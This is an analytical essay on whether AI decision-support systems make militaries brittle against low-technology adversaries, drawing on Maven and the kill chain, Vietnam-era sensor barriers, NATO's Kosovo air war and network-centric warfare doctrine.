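# Brittleness of AI-dependent militaries against low-technology adversaries

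## What AI decision support does and what brittleness means

AI decision support is software that helps military staff decide what to attack and how. It detects objects in images, combines intelligence, proposes or ranks targets, or drafts assessments, and a human then makes the decision. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks a target by itself after launch. Militaries have used similar computer aids since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). The early ones ran on elaborate decision trees that people wrote by hand, while the newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. Ukraine has Delta, Israel has Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with its own systems, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). The best-documented example is the American Maven Smart System, built by the software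 company Palantir. It had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

Brittleness is a tendency to work well in expected conditions and to fail sharply, often without warning, when the conditions or the enemy change. The worry that AI makes armed forces brittle is recent, but since the 1960s, forces with better sensors, computers and networks have repeatedly had trouble with opponents who hid, dispersed, set out decoys or sent orders by hand. Historians and soldiers disagree about how much the technology was to blame and whether AI makes the problem worse or better.

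### One target's path through the kill chain

The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The think tank EGIC gives the standard military list: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A mobile missile launcher is a good example because it is valuable, it moves, and its crew wants to hide it.

Drones, satellites, radars and listening posts collect far more data than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). AI helps by detecting objects in this data. A computer-vision model trained on labelled pictures of launchers, for example, scans video and draws a yellow box around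 anything that looks like one. An analyst can confirm or correct the label.

AI software can correctly detect a vehicle without establishing who is in it or whether it is a valid target. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most American surveillance was pointed at the compound, Maven's software picked out a nearby vehicle that human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm, as Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Barakat said the three were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

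Fusion, which combines several kinds of intelligence, is meant to close that gap. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing *The Economist*, describes how it might work for the launcher, in a scenario in which an Iranian mentions on Telegram that one passed the house and Maven matches the post with satellite data on emissions from military radios. In 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Clues that are weak alone can together justify a strike if they are independent. If the enemy has parked a dummy launcher beside a working radio, two of the sources agree only because the enemy arranged both.

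Commanders can then have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A second algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or missiles for the strike, and the user compares time to strike, distance and fuel. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users question all this in plain English. Accounts differ on how much more they do. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Anthropic's model Claude as an add-on that connects other modules and does not itself recommend targets, whereas the Arms Control Association attributes the target lists to Claude and Maven combined.

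Human approval has several stages. Intelligence staff keep a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools, a "weaponeer" matches munitions to targets, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. According to Defense One, US policy still requires humans to select every target. AI reduces the work around that choice. In exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps matched the output of a cell of about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

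An aircrew or missile unit then carries out the strike, and the software can transmit the order. The last step is battle damage assessment, the estimate of what the strike destroyed. AI helps review images and reports for this estimate, which is used to draw up the next target list. Mistakes at this step are easy to miss, because if a dummy looked like a launcher in the sensor data, its wreckage may also look like a launcher's.

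In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the whole system as a series of algorithms whose flaws feed into one another. If five steps are each right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors and nobody catching them in between, the final result is correct only about 77 per cent of the time. People sit between the steps to catch errors, so the system's reliability depends a good deal on whether they have the time and inclination to do it.

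### Brittleness, gradual decline and ordinary defeat

The technical cause of brittleness is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the conditions it meets in use. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned in 2025 that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. It added that combat data is scarce and that deception skews what there is. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the problem arises because developers train such software instead of programming it, so nobody can reliably predict what it will do outside the training conditions.

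A hypothetical example shows how a system can fail sharply without any fault in the detector. Suppose an area holds 10 launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, and a detector flags nine in ten launchers and one in a hundred of the other vehicles. Analysts get 19 alerts, of which nine, or about 47 per cent, are real launchers. The enemy then sets out 40 inflatable launchers, each of which fools the detector nine times in ten. Analysts now get 55 alerts, but still only nine real launchers, or about 16 per cent. The detector performs exactly as it did in tests against real launchers, and the screen may look no different. To discover the problem, somebody has to check with another kind of sensor or on the ground.

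Brittleness differs from gradual loss of performance, which comes with its own warning. As fog thickens, for example, operators can see a camera's picture going grey, so they trust it less or fly lower. Brittleness also differs from ordinary defeat. An army can lose with every system working because it is outnumbered, short of ammunition, or fighting for something that force cannot achieve.

Brittleness is a property of the whole force as well as its software. An army that notices the bad alerts within a day and goes back to human scouts has a brittle detector but a fairly sturdy organisation. The fallback mode, meaning the way a force operates when its networks or AI tools are lost or distrusted, determines how much harm a software failure does. A force that relies on the 20-person targeting cell may have little to fall back on if the other 1,980 people have moved to different jobs and forgotten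 the old one.

### Three separate questions

People often use "AI risk" to cover three separate questions about a system: whether a weaker enemy can exploit it, whether its users trust it too much, and whether it makes escalation more likely. Escalation means a rise in the violence or scope of a conflict, including one that nobody intended. The answers can differ for the same system. Operators may trust a system too much even if no enemy has ever fooled it, and two nervous governments may become more likely to strike first because of a system that everyone rightly trusts.

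Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, list both technical and human failures. An enemy can corrupt training data or feed the software false sensor readings. Even without such interference, a model that has learned to give advice "coherent with existing doctrine" may do badly against irregular tactics, which by their nature are hard to anticipate in training. They also worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or to overlook what it misses, and about people gradually losing skill when they stop doing the analysis themselves. Their examples of technical failure come from experiments with advanced models, so they show what could go wrong in a war but give little evidence of how often it does.

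The Australian National University's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) likewise treats automation bias and unintended escalation as separate problems. Another CSET study describes two routes to escalation. In the first, bad information from a poorly trained or insecure system may start a crisis by accident. In the second, a government may discover that someone has tampered with its AI, begin to doubt that its key weapons would work or survive, and decide to act before it is too late. Exploitation can therefore lead to escalation even if the AI produces no faulty output.

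### Cheap prediction and what the enemy does about it

Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (*International Security*, 2022) makes the best-known argument about why war is difficult for AI. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as what will happen next or what is under a camouflage net. Judgement means deciding how much each outcome is worth. Software can forecast rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

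The same division applies to the launcher. If *p* is the probability that the object is real, *V* the value of destroying a real one, and *H* the harm of hitting something else, perhaps a family's truck, then a strike is worthwhile when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or when *p* exceeds *H*/(*V* + *H*), if nothing else matters. A commander who thinks the mistake is nine times as bad as the success is good should demand 90 per cent certainty, while one who weighs them equally needs only 50 per cent. Better software improves the estimate of *p*, but someone still has to choose *V* and *H*.

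From economics Goldfarb and Lindsay take the idea of complements, goods that people use together. When bread gets cheaper, the market for butter grows. Machine learning has made prediction cheap, so the things that go with it, good data and clear judgement, become more valuable. Businesses such as Amazon can supply both. Armies at war often can't, and the earlier *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), also by Goldfarb and Lindsay, sorts military tasks accordingly:

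| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | Humans and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | Humans have the advantage (strategy, command) |

An enemy who faces good machine prediction will attack the data and judgement that make it useful, which matters most for brittleness. The enemy can adopt tactics that are hard to detect, poison the data, or spread disinformation. It can also present morally fraught targets, so that hitting them splits the attacker's public or its allies. As Goldfarb and Lindsay put it, "the enemy will go beyond the training set." They expect wars with AI to be longer and more ambiguous as a result.

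In The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay predicted that AI would bring delays and confusion rather than faster, more decisive operations. Their prediction about speed looks doubtful, as a Pentagon official credits Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. Their prediction about decisiveness looks better, because Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, finds that the faster and larger strikes did not bring strategic success.

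The theory also has a weakness, because prediction and judgement are hard to separate in practice. A list of targets ranked by importance already contains a judgement about what is important. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly argue that these systems structure the decision before the human gets involved. If so, commanders may find it hard to follow the sound advice to keep the judgement for themselves.

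### "Low-technology" is a matter of degree

A low-technology adversary is an opponent who relies mainly on cheap, simple or improvised means, even if it owns some advanced weapons. Few such opponents are primitive. A $500 drone that can destroy a tank worth millions contains a camera, a radio and a flight computer, and some of the cheap drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable for up to 10 kilometres to prevent jamming. The same country can also use both high and low technology. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* reports that Russia builds glide bombs and directed-energy weapons, and that its army has also gone back to moving supplies with donkeys and horses because AI-enabled drones have become good at finding vehicles.

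Weaker opponents use AI too. Ross Coffman, a retired US lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that Iran and North Korea, along with China and Russia, aim to replace humans with AI in some weapons. It is therefore usually more useful to compare particular means, such as a donkey and a vehicle detector, than to compare a modern army with a backward one.

### The case that AI makes forces sturdier

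Many defence analysts think AI makes militaries less brittle, contrary to the brittleness argument. Surprise does the most damage when nobody notices it, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that AI can detect patterns and anomalies that people miss, without needing sleep. A good system can flag unusual enemy behaviour to a commander, take in new streams of data during an operation, and let staff rebuild their displays and procedures around a situation nobody planned for. A force needs these abilities to recover from surprise. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. They could use the time saved on gathering to question the results.

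The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, extends the optimistic case to jamming and cyber attack. It argues that autonomous systems could keep tracking a target after losing contact with their operator, and that decision support could help troops piece together fragmented information. It concedes that testing and training lag behind the technology, and expects adversaries to exploit that gap. AI therefore helps a force recover from a surprise only if the software has been exposed to something similar before, or if its users know when to stop relying on it.

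### What counts as evidence

A rich army's failure against a poor one establishes brittleness only if there is evidence that the technology failed or misled its users and that this affected the result. Three kinds of failure can look alike: the enemy fooled or disabled the system, people trusted a working system beyond its limits, or the system worked but the strategy failed. Only the first two can be evidence of brittleness, and Steckler's finding about the Iran strikes, taken alone, belongs with the third. The failure of Russia's plan for a quick victory in Ukraine in 2022 is not evidence either, if Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that the failure had more to do with the insularity of Russia's leaders than with the quality of their data.

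"Result" also needs a level, such as an engagement or a campaign. A decoy that draws one missile changes one engagement. Decoys change a campaign only if they draw so many missiles, or so much attention, that the real weapons survive and affect the outcome. The force should be compared with the same force without the software, not with perfection. Human staffs using older methods bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

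Wood and colleagues add that critics should specify which system they mean, because a criticism of one kind of military AI will not always apply to another. For example, a trick that defeats an object detector does not prove that a language model will write bad assessments.

Even Barisha is hard to classify by these standards. The detection was accurate and the raid succeeded, so we can learn little from the strike about whether an enemy could exploit Maven. If Barakat's account is true, people drew a wrong and fatal conclusion from a correct detection, perhaps either because they trusted the software too far or because a commander in the middle of a raid would have fired on any approaching vehicle. The Pentagon carried out a second review but never released the results.

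## Vietnam and Kosovo, 1966–1999: sensors, decoys and disputed kill counts

From 1967 to 1972 the US Air Force used electronic sensors and a computer centre to find supply trucks in the jungles of Laos. In 1999 NATO aircraft looked for Yugoslav tanks in Kosovo with radar, satellite pictures and drones. Both forces divided the work much as AI decision support does, with machines finding possible targets and people deciding what to bomb, though neither had AI in today's sense. Both also claimed to have destroyed far more than anyone could later confirm.

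### McNamara's barrier

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads, paths and rivers through Laos. By 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam itself and wanted another way to cut the supplies. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, had suggested a line of barbed wire and mines. That summer McNamara asked the Jasons, a group of academic scientists who advised the Pentagon, to assess the idea.

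*The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official US Air Force history, describes the Jasons' proposal. Aircraft would scatter acoustic sensors, adapted from submarine-hunting equipment, along the trail, together with thousands of aspirin-sized mines that made a noise when someone stepped on or drove over them. The sensors would transmit the noise to an aircraft overhead, which would relay it to a control centre, where analysts would send bombers. The Jasons expected this to cost about $800 million, not counting the aircraft. They also warned that the enemy might trick the sensors, sweep the mines or find new routes, and that the United States would need patience and ingenuity to stay ahead.

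McNamara planned a second barrier, of bunkers, wire and minefields, just south of the border between the two Vietnams. North Vietnamese artillery stopped the work early in 1968, when it had produced little more than four bases. The electronic part in Laos went ahead under the name Igloo White.

### How Igloo White worked

Navy and Air Force planes dropped the sensors in strings along known roads. The most common type was a 31-inch spike that buried itself in the soil and picked up vibrations from people and vehicles. Others were microphones that hung in the trees from camouflaged parachutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) puts the number of sensors at about 20,000. This presumably covers the whole operation, because the batteries ran down within weeks or months, and Nalty counts just over 800 in place during the dry season of 1970–71.

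The signals were too weak to reach the base, so an aircraft circled over the area day and night to relay them to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Two IBM computers there, the most powerful then available, matched each signal to a place on the map. A former target analyst at the centre explains on a travel website, The Ho Chi Minh Trail, that the computer printout gave every seismic sensor a score from 0 to 9 for each minute, depending on how many seconds it had been active. Analysts used the pattern of scores to work out a convoy's size, speed and direction. For example, if a truck passed one sensor at 10:00 and another a kilometre further on at 10:04, it was doing 15 kilometres an hour and would reach a bend 5 kilometres past the second sensor at 10:24.

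The analysts passed good targets to a controller in a flying command post, who called in a strike. Bombers could sometimes arrive within five minutes. They scattered their weapons over an area because the sensors gave only a rough location and nobody could see the trucks. The AC-130 gunships, large planes with side-firing guns and their own night-vision equipment, found most of their targets themselves.

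Wind, thunder, rain, earth tremors and animals, especially frogs, caused false alarms. Dropping the sensors in strings made these easier to identify, since a truck should set off the sensors in order, thunder all of them together, and a frog only one. In tests in December 1967, the centre located convoys precisely enough for aircraft to hit them. The sensors did well again a few weeks later at Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base, where the enemy had massed in a small area. People on foot along the trail were harder to find. Even in ideal conditions, a seismic sensor could detect a walking man at no more than 165 feet, and in rain forest the range fell by up to 40 per cent.

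According to Nalty, the system cost about $2 billion to set up, including laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft, and around $200 million a year to run.

### Counting trucks

The Seventh Air Force, which ran the air war over Laos, measured its progress in trucks. It reported 6,000 destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. In April 1971 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee noted that the last figure was well above the American embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. According to the staff, most US officials, including Air Force officers, cut such claims by about 30 per cent, while the CIA, which had agents among the enemy, and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut them by 75 per cent. Neither discount was based on a count of wrecks. Applied to the 1970–71 claim, they give totals of about 14,000 and 5,000 trucks.

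Air Force intelligence gives reason for the same doubt. Analysts at Nakhon Phanom estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any one time. If the full claim of 20,926 for 1970–71 is right, American aircraft destroyed or damaged the entire fleet six times over in less than seven months. That is barely possible, since crews could repair damaged trucks and North Vietnam could import new ones. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian whose work Air & Space Forces Magazine cites, found a rough match between the trucks imported and the trucks claimed as destroyed, and thinks the claims are a reasonable starting point. Nalty is more doubtful, because North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970. It ordered many more in 1971, but it was then preparing an invasion and would have needed them whatever its losses in Laos.

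Aircrews generally counted a truck as destroyed if it exploded or burned. AC-130s were credited with 12,741 trucks in 1970–71. To check the claims, their crews tried to record images from the television and infrared sensors they used to find targets. Fires and explosions blinded the cameras, so interpreters could confirm no more than half of the reported hits, and a truck that had been hit might still run. One commander suspected the airborne spotters were telling headquarters what it wanted to hear. Major General Alton Slay, the Seventh Air Force's head of operations, doubted that anyone could prove the night attacks guided by ground sensors had destroyed a single truck.

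Estimates of how much cargo got through varied even more. The Seventh Air Force first reported that less than 12 per cent of what entered Laos in 1970–71 had survived. General William Momyer, who had commanded it earlier in the war, later put the figure for that season at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, who analysed the war for the Pentagon, thought more than two-thirds of the cargo sent down the trail reached the battlefield. George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968–69, thought bombing could impede at most 10 to 15 per cent of the enemy's logistics. These estimates cover different periods, but that hardly explains such a wide range.

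Momyer argued that the results on the battlefield settled the matter, because the enemy launched no major attack in the spring of 1971, when South Vietnam was most vulnerable. A Pentagon review group pointed out that the North Vietnamese might have been short of supplies or might have been saving them until the Americans had gone. In March 1972 they invaded, with tanks that had come down the trail undetected. Colonel Herman Gilster, an Air Force analyst, then suggested that they might have attacked because the bombing was working and their stocks in the South were running low. He may have been right, but if a quiet spring and an invasion both count as signs of success, it is unclear what evidence could have shown that the bombing was failing.

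### What the North Vietnamese did about the sensors

The best-documented countermeasures were simple. Soldiers and labourers covered the roads with canopies of vines, branches and even potted plants, and by January 1973 a truck could drive the length of the trail without leaving cover except at rivers. Some bridges lay just under the water's surface. Convoys set out in the late afternoon, after the day patrols left and before the gunships, which needed darkness, arrived. Engineers built a mile or two of new road a day even at the peak of the bombing, and drivers who took the new stretches often bypassed a string of sensors, not necessarily knowing it was there.

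American recordings are also good evidence that soldiers removed some of the sensors. On one tape, a work party chops down a tree to get at a sensor and the tree falls on them. On another, a sergeant sends a man up a tree to fetch a sensor's parachute, which he wants for his girlfriend's dress. Major General Dinh Duc Thieu, who ran North Vietnam's logistics, said his men could tell when a plane was dropping sensors because it dived at a shallower angle than a bomber and the objects seemed to fall more slowly. Nalty adds that they could then destroy, avoid or deceive the sensors, perhaps by playing a recording of truck noise, but he gives no case in which they used a recording.

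Other stories are less well supported. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that soldiers herded animals past the sensors and hung buckets of urine from branches, which might have fooled a chemical sensor designed to detect people, but it names no witness. Soldiers are also said to have moved sensors around, or driven trucks in circles near them to simulate a big convoy. According to The Ho Chi Minh Trail, nobody has verified these stories, and the former analyst quoted on the site gives two reasons to doubt them. He says his colleagues would have noticed a missing sensor in the printouts, and that driving in circles at night on a narrow road full of bomb craters would have been extremely difficult. These objections are sensible, but he worked from the printouts, so he was poorly placed to notice a convincing fake.

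The supplies kept moving for reasons that had little to do with fooling sensors. Thayer estimated that only about a twentieth of North Vietnam's imports went down the trail, because the forces in the South didn't need much. The Soviet Union, China and other allies paid for the lost equipment. When stocks ran low, the North Vietnamese could usually avoid battle until they had rebuilt them. The Air Force also bombed much the same choke points every dry season, so the enemy knew where to put repair crews and anti-aircraft guns. Nalty concludes that bombing the trail could not succeed unless ground fighting also forced the enemy to use up supplies. If he is right, better sensors would have helped the Air Force destroy more trucks but would not have saved the plan. The inflated counts probably did their damage by making headquarters believe that a failing plan was gradually working.

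### Hidden tanks in Kosovo

In March 1999 NATO began a 78-day bombing campaign against Yugoslavia to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, end the abuse and expulsion of ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. NATO had ruled out a ground invasion at the start, and Lambeth (2001), in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a study by the RAND research institute for the US Air Force, blames this for much of the trouble that followed. Troops who expect an invasion have to put their tanks where they can block the roads, and aircraft can find them there. The Serbian units faced no invasion, so they switched off their engines, hid their vehicles in barns, churches and woods, and waited. They needed only about 20 men and one vehicle to terrorise a village.

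NATO's pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of guns and shoulder-launched missiles. Cloud covered more than half the sky for most of the war, and airborne radar could not cover some of the valleys. After three weeks, NATO's analysts could not confirm that airstrikes had destroyed a single Yugoslav tank or military vehicle.

The Serbs also built decoy tanks out of milk-carton material and tilted the chimneys of wood stoves to look like gun barrels. They put water containers inside some decoys so that the water would warm in the sun and give off heat like a real vehicle. These decoys fooled both pilots and infrared sensors, and people have since adapted the idea to machine vision.

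NATO's procedures made errors hard to catch. Lambeth quotes an officer at the air operations centre who said that, for much of the war, nobody could link a strike on a newly found target to the enemy unit that the target belonged to. The centre therefore had no record of how much damage each unit had suffered, and it often sent aircraft to attack targets that other aircraft had already hit.

### Four counts of the same losses

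| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 | Running estimate made during the war |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 | Losses that its commander in Kosovo admitted |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 | Pilots' reports of hits that had other support |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 | Wrecks that a survey team found |

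The Pentagon announced its figures on June 10, as the war ended. *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), a RAND study for the US Army, notes that the briefing slides did not specify whether the vehicles had been destroyed, damaged or just attacked, although the defense secretary, William Cohen, spoke of destruction. Reporters then watched the Serbs drive out of Kosovo in what looked like good order. General Nebojsa Pavkovic, the Yugoslav commander, put his losses at 13 tanks. He was an unreliable source, since he also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO planes when the real number was two.

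General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, ordered a recount. About 200 people spent nine weeks reviewing 1,955 reports in which pilots believed they had hit a mobile target. They accepted a report only if at least one other source supported it, such as cockpit video, a satellite picture or the account of an airborne spotter, and they rejected nearly half. This left 93 tanks. Investigators had found wrecks for 26 of them. The other 67 were "assessed strikes", meaning a weapon had probably hit a real target but might not have destroyed it.

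*Newsweek* then obtained a draft report by the team that had searched Kosovo on the ground, and accused the Air Force of concealing that only 14 tanks had been destroyed. The main rebuttals are *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* and *True Blue*, both published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2000. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, and Rebecca Grant, who wrote the second article, had worked as a consultant on the Air Force's analysis of the war, but their case is good. The survey team had gone to Kosovo to study how well the bombs worked, and it recorded only what was left. The freshest site was four weeks old, and by then the Serbs had used about 100 heavy transporters to take away what they could salvage, as armies normally do. The figure of 14 also left out 12 self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air and had been counted as tanks by NATO, so the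 proper comparison is between 26 wrecks and 93 hits.

Counting the tanks that left Kosovo does little to settle how many were destroyed. NATO observers counted 220 leaving, and estimates of how many had been there originally range from 300 to 400, which leaves between 80 and 180 missing. The lower figure fits the September count, and the higher one exceeds even the Pentagon's. But the original number was an intelligence estimate, and the observers may have missed some of the tanks that left.

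The Air Force is right that a count of abandoned wrecks may not include every loss. The 26 wrecks are a minimum, and the true figure was probably higher, but it is very hard to tell by how much. Where investigators found no tank, the Serbs could have towed away a wreck, driven off an undamaged tank or removed a decoy. At the best-documented sites, investigators found oil and shrapnel in the crater and drag marks leading to the road, which is strong evidence of a real vehicle. According to Lambeth, many of the other hits had only one piece of supporting evidence, such as a cockpit video.

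### When the check repeats the mistake

A cockpit video is a weak check on a pilot's report, because the same decoy can fool both the pilot and the video's reviewers. Video review and site visits both satisfy a rule that every claim needs two sources, but they can produce different counts. Suppose that pilots attack 50 tanks and 50 decoys. If video reviewers recognise every tank but also accept nine decoys in ten, they will confirm 95 targets as tanks, including 45 decoys. If site inspectors also recognise every tank but accept only one decoy in ten, they will confirm 55, including five decoys.

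NATO's September count included 25 decoys among 1,102 confirmed strikes. Grant cites this figure to argue that the assessment was reasonable and perhaps conservative, but it can include only the decoys that somebody recognised. Clark had earlier cut a claim of 150 tanks to 110 after learning that many were decoys, so the real number of decoys struck may well have been higher than 25.

Phil Haun, who directed strikes over Kosovo from an A-10 attack plane, went back in 2010 to check six of his own attacks. *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) describes two of them in detail. In one, on April 8, 1999, after a drone spotted a small armoured convoy, Haun saw the vehicles himself and hit what he took for a self-propelled gun. When he returned, villagers described the same attack and showed him the damage from the exploding ammunition.

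In the other case, on May 12, Haun noticed a long metal barn. Nearby were freshly dug earth banks of the kind that protect tanks, with heavy tracks leading from them to the barn. Intelligence had reported tanks in the village. The day before, other pilots from his squadron had attacked a similar building where a drone had detected military vehicles, and had reported explosions and yellowish-green smoke. Haun got permission to attack and bombed the barn, which burned and gave off smoke of the same colour. For more than ten years he believed that he had destroyed Serbian armour. In 2010 the family who owned the barn told him that there had been tanks in it, but they had left the day before he came. The bombs had killed 60 sheep and destroyed a tractor and a car. The farmer and his wife were in the house next door and escaped into the woods.

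Every clue Haun used was accurate, and there was no decoy. The information was a day old, and he took the smoke as confirmation because he had heard of similar smoke after a strike that everyone thought had succeeded. He could not have discovered his mistake from the air. He recommends that in future wars assessment teams start gathering evidence during the fighting and go in with the first ground troops.

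In Laos the Americans had even less chance of finding out. They sent only small raiding parties and a few teams of local road-watchers to the trail, and the sensors covered only the roads they already knew about. If the sensors showed less traffic on a road, bombs might have stopped the trucks, or the drivers might have found another route. Analysts needed information from outside the system to tell which.

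### Why NATO won anyway

Milosevic accepted NATO's terms in early June, although most of his army in Kosovo had survived. Lambeth attributes his decision mainly to the bombing of industry, electricity and other fixed targets in Serbia, which could not be hidden. Milosevic had also lost Russia's support, a UN tribunal had indicted him for war crimes, and a ground invasion was starting to look possible. The attacks on troops in Kosovo took up most of the ground-attack flights and achieved little. Nardulli and colleagues likewise conclude that the damage to those troops was fairly modest. This agreement is telling because the studies were paid for by the Army, which had some reason to play down air power, and the Air Force, which had strong reason to play it up.

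Air & Space Forces Magazine makes the opposing case. Confirmed hits rose to about 28 a day in June, and Grant doubts that Milosevic would have given in if his army had still been free to move around Kosovo. Clark also said the strikes had forced the Serbs to keep their heavy equipment hidden. This argument has some merit, and Haun agrees that a low tank count may only mean the crews were too frightened to bring their tanks out. He still judges the attacks a failure, because the Serbs went on driving people from their homes, using rifles and stolen cars.

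Haun's test is better than counting tanks because it measures what NATO was trying to achieve. It also doesn't rely on the sensors that chose the targets. In April, NATO could tell that it was not protecting the refugees because they were still pouring over the border, whatever the cockpit videos showed. A total of targets struck, like the one the Pentagon gave for Iran in 2026, can't provide that kind of independent check.

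By the same test, the decoys did only limited harm. General John Jumper, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, said that his side had plenty of bombs to use on decoys, and that it was safer for pilots to hit anything that looked like a target than to circle over the guns to make sure. Haun mostly agrees but warns that decoys could matter much more in a war where precision weapons are running short.

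## Network-centric warfare and the Millennium Challenge war game, 1998–2002

In January 1998, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, argued that a force whose units all share the same information can coordinate itself and act faster than its enemy. They called this network-centric warfare. In the summer of 2002, the US military tested some closely related ideas in Millennium Challenge, the largest war game it had ever held. On the fourth day, the officer playing the enemy destroyed or disabled much of the American fleet, and people still disagree about what that proved.

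### The case for the network

Admiral William Owens, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had presented much of this argument two years earlier in *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* (Owens, 1996). He described sensors, computers and communications, and precision weapons as improving separately, and thought the big gain would come from linking them. Commanders would get "dominant battle space knowledge", ranging from automatic target recognition to an understanding of the enemy's plans. They would see the results of each strike sooner and make their next move before the enemy had reacted to the last one. They might also need fewer troops.

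Cebrowski also thought that large, complicated operations work better when units coordinate from the bottom up, rather than from the top as commanders usually have them do, according to Route Fifty's *Cebrowski makes call for bottom-up IT* (1998). Units that share one picture of the battle and know what their commander wants could "self-synchronize", or coordinate without waiting for orders. Suppose a helicopter spots a hostile boat moving at 30 knots. If the report goes through four headquarters and each takes five minutes, the boat travels 10 nautical miles before a ship gets the order to fire. If the nearest ship sees the helicopter's picture directly and fires within two minutes, the boat travels at most one nautical mile.

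In 2001 the Pentagon presented the theory to Congress as a chain of causes. In the summary by AFCEA, an association for military communications, networks help units share information, sharing gives them a better common picture, and that picture lets them work together faster, which makes the force more effective. Cebrowski insisted in *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age* that the theory was about how people and organisations behave, not narrowly about technology.

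Owens conceded that if the parts of a system strengthen each other, the whole may fail catastrophically when an enemy corrupts a central part, which is close to what people now call brittleness. He answered that engineers would look for the flaws first, that new equipment such as fibre-optic cable was harder to tap, and that spare connections would let the system degrade gradually. He expected enemies to adapt, but thought a networked force would learn faster. These are reasonable answers to an enemy who attacks the network, but they help less against one who keeps his plans off any channel the network can monitor.

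Another critic, the Marine colonel T. X. Hammes, objected in *War Isn't A Rational Business* that Cebrowski and Garstka relied on business studies to predict that a networked force would leave its enemies no choice but to submit. Supporters called this "lock-out", after VHS videotape's shutting out of the rival Beta format. The analogy is weak because a company that loses a format war can make something else, while a government facing overthrow may as well go on fighting.

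Some official advisers went further than Cebrowski. In a study for the Army Science Board, Dickinson, Woodmansee and colleagues (2001), in *Technical and Tactical Opportunities for Revolutionary Advances in Rapidly Deployable Joint Ground* *Forces*, defined information dominance as a ratio:

information dominance = Blue information ÷ Red information

Blue is the American side and Red is the enemy, and the ratio should be well above one. The study states that analysts no longer need to evaluate imagery to get useful information from it. Yet one of its slides has a question mark after "automatic target recognition", and the text says that radar could find metal objects under trees but probably not identify them. The ratio is also flawed, because if false reports count as information, Red can raise Blue's score by sending it false reports.

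### What the exercise tested

Joint Forces Command, which was responsible for developing ideas that all the services could use, called its own version of fast, well-informed war "rapid decisive operations". In *Millennium Challenge 2002 Setting the Mark* (2002), Grover Myers, an analyst at the command, gives the hypothesis that an American force of 2007 should be able to fight this way against a determined enemy if it had a better headquarters, an "operational net assessment" and "effects-based operations".

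In effects-based operations, planners decide what they want the enemy to do, or stop doing, and then choose the action most likely to cause it. They treat the enemy as a system and look for its most important links. In the game, for example, Blue wanted to reduce Red's oil income, so it cut the electricity to oil production and left the rest of the grid alone.

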